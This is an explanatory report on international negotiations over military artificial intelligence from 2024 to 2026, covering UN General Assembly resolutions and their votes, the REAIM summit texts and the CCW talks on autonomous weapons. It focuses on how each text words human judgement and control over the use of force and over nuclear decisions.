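The presidents also agreed on a sentence about developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible" manner. The wording is nearly the same as in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, and it commits neither side to anything specific.

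### Resolution 79/239

In October, the Netherlands and South Korea brought a draft resolution on military AI to the UN General Assembly's First Committee. It had 22 sponsors, including the United States and Brazil, although Brazil had declined to endorse the Hague Call. More than 60 delegations had joined by the time the committee voted.

The committee approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against. Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. China, India and Israel, which are not on the Seoul list, neither opposed the draft nor abstained. The full Assembly adopted the text on 24 December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions; the United States voted in favour (UN General Assembly).

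In the first of nine operative paragraphs of *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), the UN General Assembly affirms that international law, including the UN Charter, IHL and human rights law, applies throughout the life of military AI. The Assembly also encourages states to keep assessing the technology and to hold exchanges about it, and calls on them to share knowledge with developing countries voluntarily. The text's wide support is easier to understand given that none of these provisions requires a military to change how it uses AI.

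The resolution mentions human judgement once, in the preamble, where the Assembly notes that states need safeguards, including measures relating to "human judgment and control over the use of force". The wording is almost identical to the Blueprint's, but the Blueprint lists it among the requirements for responsible use, while the resolution includes it as background. The nine operative paragraphs mention neither judgement nor control. The resolution omits the Blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons and its statement that responsibility can never pass to a machine. It keeps the warnings about miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict, also in the preamble.

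The resolution's seventh paragraph has the most practical effect. In it, the General Assembly asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", and to report to the next session with a catalogue of proposed norms. In the eighth paragraph, the Assembly also invites views from the Red Cross, researchers, campaigners and companies. The Russian Federation submitted its views even though it had voted against the resolution.

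### Does any of this reach the decision to go to war?

Erskine and Miller call the resort to force a "regulatory blind spot". In their view, diplomats concentrate on weapons and targeting and have rarely discussed AI that could start a war or advise a government to start one. They attribute this to several factors. Software that advises a cabinet does not look like part of a "kill chain", and much of it also has civilian uses. Governments also make these decisions in secret and do not want outsiders to restrict them.

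Erskine and Miller acknowledge that the direct use of AI in decisions to go to war is still largely speculative, although companies have reportedly tested systems that predict military attacks. A diplomat could reasonably argue that targeting software should come first because it is already used in wars. Erskine and Miller also overstate their case by treating the 2023 US Declaration as a text about weapons, since its definition also covers decision support and intelligence software. But neither the Declaration nor the Hague Call has a clause on the decision to go to war, and China's 2021 rule against using AI to start a war addresses only a government's purpose in using AI.

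The 2024 texts cover the subject better, and Erskine and Miller concede that the Blueprint "inches into" it. The sentence on nuclear weapons addresses their concern most fully, because it covers both the decision and the advice behind it. The Blueprint's clauses on weapons also address part of the problem. For example, two countries' underwater drones might fire on each other and start a war that neither government wanted. The drones are AI-enabled weapons, so human judgement and control over the use of force should have applied to them.

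Neither the Blueprint nor the resolution defines "use of force", so the phrase might even cover a cabinet's decision to attack another state. In the UN Charter, it refers to what one state does to another, whereas in the American directive it refers to firing a weapon. Paragraph 4 of the Blueprint suggests the directive's meaning, because it lists decision support only "for combat operations" and so omits software that advises on whether to begin them.

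The references to the Charter are of limited help because states already had to obey it. The difficult question is when a government may rely on an AI system's conclusion that an attack has begun. The lawyer Ashley Deeks considers this in a 2025 submission to the Secretary-General under the resolution (Erskine, in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*). A system might give a government wrong information because its developers trained it badly, another state poisoned its data, or it interacted with an adversary's system in an unintended way. Deeks thinks that a state that used force because of such an error would probably have broken international law, unless its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable or another legal excuse applied. The 2024 texts do not specify what would make relying on the system reasonable.

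So the objection mostly stands for conventional war. A government that bombs a neighbour because of a false AI warning remains responsible under paragraph 9(c), but it has made no specific promise about how to check the warning first.

The resolution at least gave critics somewhere to send proposals. In the same submission, Benjamin Zala recommends that governments limit what they use AI-assisted warnings for, and assess the risks of AI in early-warning intelligence as well as in launch orders, including when the intelligence comes from allies without nuclear weapons. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes think AI might also help leaders in a nuclear crisis recognise that an adversary is acting out of fear, but they warn against relying on it too heavily, because trust between leaders often comes from meeting face to face.

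## 2025 and 2026: the United States withdraws support and the UN takes up the subject

In June 2025, the UN Secretary-General released the report on states' views of military AI that the General Assembly had requested in resolution 79/239. It covers the opportunities and risks that states see, the norms they already have or propose, and possible next steps.

That September, South Korea convened a high-level debate on AI in the UN Security Council. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that humans "must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions", as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. This was firmer than anything governments had agreed on human judgement by then.

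### Resolution 80/58 and the American reversal

The Netherlands and South Korea returned to the First Committee that autumn with a second resolution. Its main addition was a three-day informal meeting in Geneva in 2026, open to all states as well as the Red Cross, researchers, campaigners and companies. UN staff would then write a factual summary. The UN secretariat estimated the extra cost at just under $78,000.

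The committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Klare, though the UN's automatic transcript gives 163 votes in favour. The full Assembly adopted the draft on 1 December as resolution 80/58 and voted on two other AI resolutions the same day. The table gives the results from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

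| Subject | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI (80/58) | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command (80/23) | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Britain, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

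The United States voted for the 2024 resolution on military AI, but its delegate later told the committee that Washington "will reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", according to the United Nations transcript *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The United States argued that the resolution could lead to a global regime with centralised control over the technology and over American "war fighters".

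A three-day meeting and a factual summary hardly amount to that regime. But the Americans were objecting to where the process might lead, and the Dutch delegate had said that the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint". A government that wants no UN rules at all therefore has some reason to oppose even the first step.

Alongside the vote, the delegate said the United States welcomed engagement with other nations outside the UN. That offer is less convincing, because the United States has suspended its work on the Political Declaration, its own initiative outside the UN. The endorsing states' promises still stand, but the government that led the effort is no longer working on it.

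Russia complained that the draft promoted "an exclusively Western approach" built on the idea of responsible use, with criteria unknown to IHL. It also objected to the draft's emphasis on risks, arguing that AI in weapons can reduce errors and miscalculation. AI may reduce errors by helping a missile find its target more accurately, but this has little bearing on the political miscalculations that could start a war.

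### The vote on the human judgement paragraph

The committee also voted separately on 14 paragraphs of the draft and kept them all. It kept the preamble's paragraph on human judgement by 147 votes to 2, with 8 abstentions. Russia and Iran had both announced that they would vote against that paragraph. If they did, theirs were the only two votes against it, and the United States, which voted against the resolution as a whole, did not vote against this paragraph.

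The two votes show very little about how Russia or Iran regards human judgement. Neither government argued that machines should decide on the use of force. Iran said it would oppose every paragraph that used the term "responsible application", which it found ambiguous and restrictive.

Some of the sharper criticism of the wording came from states that voted in favour. Mexico's delegate regretted the resistance to clear references to "significant human control", presumably an interpreter's rendering of the campaigners' "meaningful human control", and also complained that the sponsors had defined "responsible" themselves before other states could agree on its meaning. Egypt said that human control should not appear in a "thinned out manner" where lives are at stake, and wanted judgement and control defined.

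They have a point. The sponsors left human judgement in the preamble for a second year, where it commits nobody to anything, and still did not say what it involves. But 167 states voted for the resolution, and a definition strict enough to rule out approvals made in twenty seconds would presumably have lost the support of some states whose militaries use targeting software.

India and the United States both objected to the references to human rights law. India (2025) voted for the resolution but recorded that it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict, which it considers governed by IHL alone. Human rights law generally allows officials to kill only to protect life, whereas IHL lets soldiers attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat. An officer assessing a name on a machine-generated list would therefore have to apply a much stricter test under human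 rights law than under IHL.

### Resolution 80/23 on nuclear command

The nuclear resolution was the General Assembly's first on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints its operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. In the second, it urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to tell other states, voluntarily, how they carry out those policies.

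"Demands" is strong language for a body that can only recommend. The request to publish is probably more useful. The 2024 Blueprint for Action left each nuclear power to judge its own conduct. A published policy would at least let outsiders judge a government against what it had said it would do, though the government could still withhold whatever it considered a matter of national security.

The two texts also apply human control to different things. Under the Blueprint, people must control all actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision, whereas under resolution 80/23 they must control and oversee the systems. The resolution's wording is broader in one respect, because nobody has to decide which actions are critical, and the usual definition of nuclear command includes early-warning software. But it may also be easier to satisfy. In the earlier example of a leader who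 has ten minutes to respond to a machine's warning of attack, a government could say that the warning system had been under human control and oversight throughout if officers had tested it, monitored it and kept the power to switch it off, even if nobody had checked the warning itself.

"Initiate" is also a loose word. It plainly rules out a machine ordering a launch by itself, but arguably not a machine recommending one to a frightened president.

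The resolution also does not ban AI in these systems. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that urged all states to support the draft, acknowledged in its *First Committee Monitor* that the draft's language did not necessarily rule out integrating AI into nuclear command.

All nine nuclear-armed states except China, India and Pakistan voted against it. Britain, France and the United States did so even though they had promised human control over nuclear decisions in 2022 and endorsed the Blueprint's nuclear sentence in 2024. Klare links the American vote to President Donald Trump's wish to win a "race" for dominance in AI and to the administration's dislike of international controls. These motives don't explain the British and French votes, because neither country opposed resolution 80/58 or abstained on it.

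Those two more likely objected to the resolution's form. In 2022 they had made the promise in their own words. Now a majority made up almost entirely of states without nuclear weapons was demanding it of them, tying it to the elimination of their arsenals and asking them to publish doctrine. This is an inference from the text and the votes. If it is right, nuclear powers are more supportive of the principle of human control over nuclear use than the 118 to 9 vote would suggest, and less supportive of letting other states check on it.

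### A Coruña: "support, not replace"

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña in February 2026. Of the 85 states represented, 35 endorsed the outcome document, Pathways to Action, compared with 61 for the Blueprint in Seoul. Others joined later, but neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

Paragraph 12 of the document has the clearest sentence on decision support in any of the summit texts. It says that AI-enabled decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement" (REAIM). The right degree of human involvement depends on the operational context, the system's function and technical characteristics, the risks and benefits, and "human factors such as training and fatigue".

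The addition of fatigue is welcome, because an officer who has approved targets for eleven hours is likely to check the next one less carefully, and neither the American Declaration nor the Blueprint mentions it. The paragraph also applies to decision support in general, while the Blueprint singled out systems "for combat operations". It could therefore cover software that advises a defence minister on whether an attack is coming, although the text does not mention decisions to go to war.

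In other respects the text is weaker than its predecessor. It omits the phrases "human control" and "use of force" and any reference to nuclear weapons. Paragraph 12 is also only an invitation. It belongs to a list of things that endorsers "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to do, in this case to "emphasise" that software should not replace judgement. A defence ministry could do this in a speech without changing its operations.

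Paragraph 10 is firmer on responsibility, providing that states and individuals should remain accountable for "both actions and omissions". "Omissions" might cover an officer's failure to read a recommendation before approving it. The earlier texts mostly held people accountable for the decision and did not address checks they had skipped.

Most of the remaining paragraphs are practical advice of a kind the Blueprint had largely left for later discussion:

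- audit trails, with a mechanism for reporting incidents
- a training and familiarisation phase before a system enters operational use
- rules of engagement and interface designs that make clear who is accountable
- crisis-communication arrangements between states, to reduce the risk of unintended escalation

Interface design may influence an officer's judgement more than any adjective in these texts. The officer has something to judge if the screen shows the evidence for a target and which parts of the software's assessment are uncertain, but not if it shows only a name and an "approve" button.

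The drafters also warn that advances in AI may outpace the methods for testing it, and mention artificial general intelligence and "superintelligence" as possibilities. They don't say what commanders should do if that happens.

The wording on human judgement probably had little to do with the fall in support, since it is less demanding than the Blueprint's. Neither of the two leading AI powers now backed the forum that had produced the most detailed language on the subject.

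### Three days in Geneva

The meeting that resolution 80/58 set up took place on 15–17 June 2026. It was the first under UN auspices on military AI as a whole. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend.

Its absence mattered because US forces had just used such software, the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets in Iran during the American and Israeli airstrikes of February to April 2026. Experts at the meeting discussed the system, and many participants argued that software of this kind speeds up decisions, leaves less time for informed human judgement and so makes both civilian deaths and unintended escalation more likely. An American officer could have explained how long people spent on each target and what they checked.

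Most of the discussion was about conventional operations. Some participants raised AI in nuclear command, and many said that people, not machines, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Proposed remedies ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill, to exchanges of information. Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to any binding measure. Participants largely agreed only that they should keep talking. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states spend the summer considering what the General Assembly might do next.

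Judging by its votes, which show its position more clearly than its speeches, China seems comfortable with discussion at the UN but more cautious about where it leads. It neither opposed nor abstained on resolution 80/58, which fits its long-standing preference for UN-led talks. But it abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution, in which the Assembly urged the CCW parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". China has been less blunt about its caution than the United States.

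### The autonomous weapons text of September 2026

After three years of work on those elements, the CCW's expert group agreed a text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Neither the United States nor Russia blocked it. The agreed wording is "control and human judgment", whereas the chair's earlier compromise had called for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control.

The change removes the qualifier "context-appropriate", which let a military argue that a given setting called for little human involvement, so campaigners may not miss it. It also separates "human" from "control". Read literally, the new phrase requires the judgement to be human but not the control, and a military could claim to control a weapon through a timer or a geographical boundary built into its software. The new word order probably made the text easier to accept for the United States, which had rejected the term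 "human control" in March, while states that wanted control could still point to the word.

The text covers weapons, so it leaves out decision-support systems, including any that advise a cabinet on whether an invasion is coming. Even a strict and binding version would not change most of the decisions discussed in Geneva that June, but it would greatly affect the use of drones that pick their own targets after losing contact with their operators.

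In October the First Committee took up autonomous weapons again, and 163 states voted for that year's resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Almost the same number had supported the Assembly's resolution the previous December. The CCW parties had yet to decide whether to open negotiations on the experts' text, which Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, described as a possible basis for a future instrument.

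### The Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for their Review Conference, which can open negotiations on a new protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Midway through the week, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

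All 128 parties had to agree for the talks to succeed. The talks ran through the last night and broke down shortly before five on Saturday morning over Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays The Guardian's account. The same site had earlier reported that the United States was also trying to block binding rules.

The conference settled for asking states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might carry no legal obligations. The talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that the expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

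The expert group also works by consensus, so Russia can block a binding recommendation in 2028 just as it blocked a negotiation in 2026. The states that want a treaty could take the subject to the General Assembly, where they appear to have a majority. They would then have to decide how useful a treaty on autonomous weapons would be without Russia, Israel and the United States, which all voted against the 2025 resolution.
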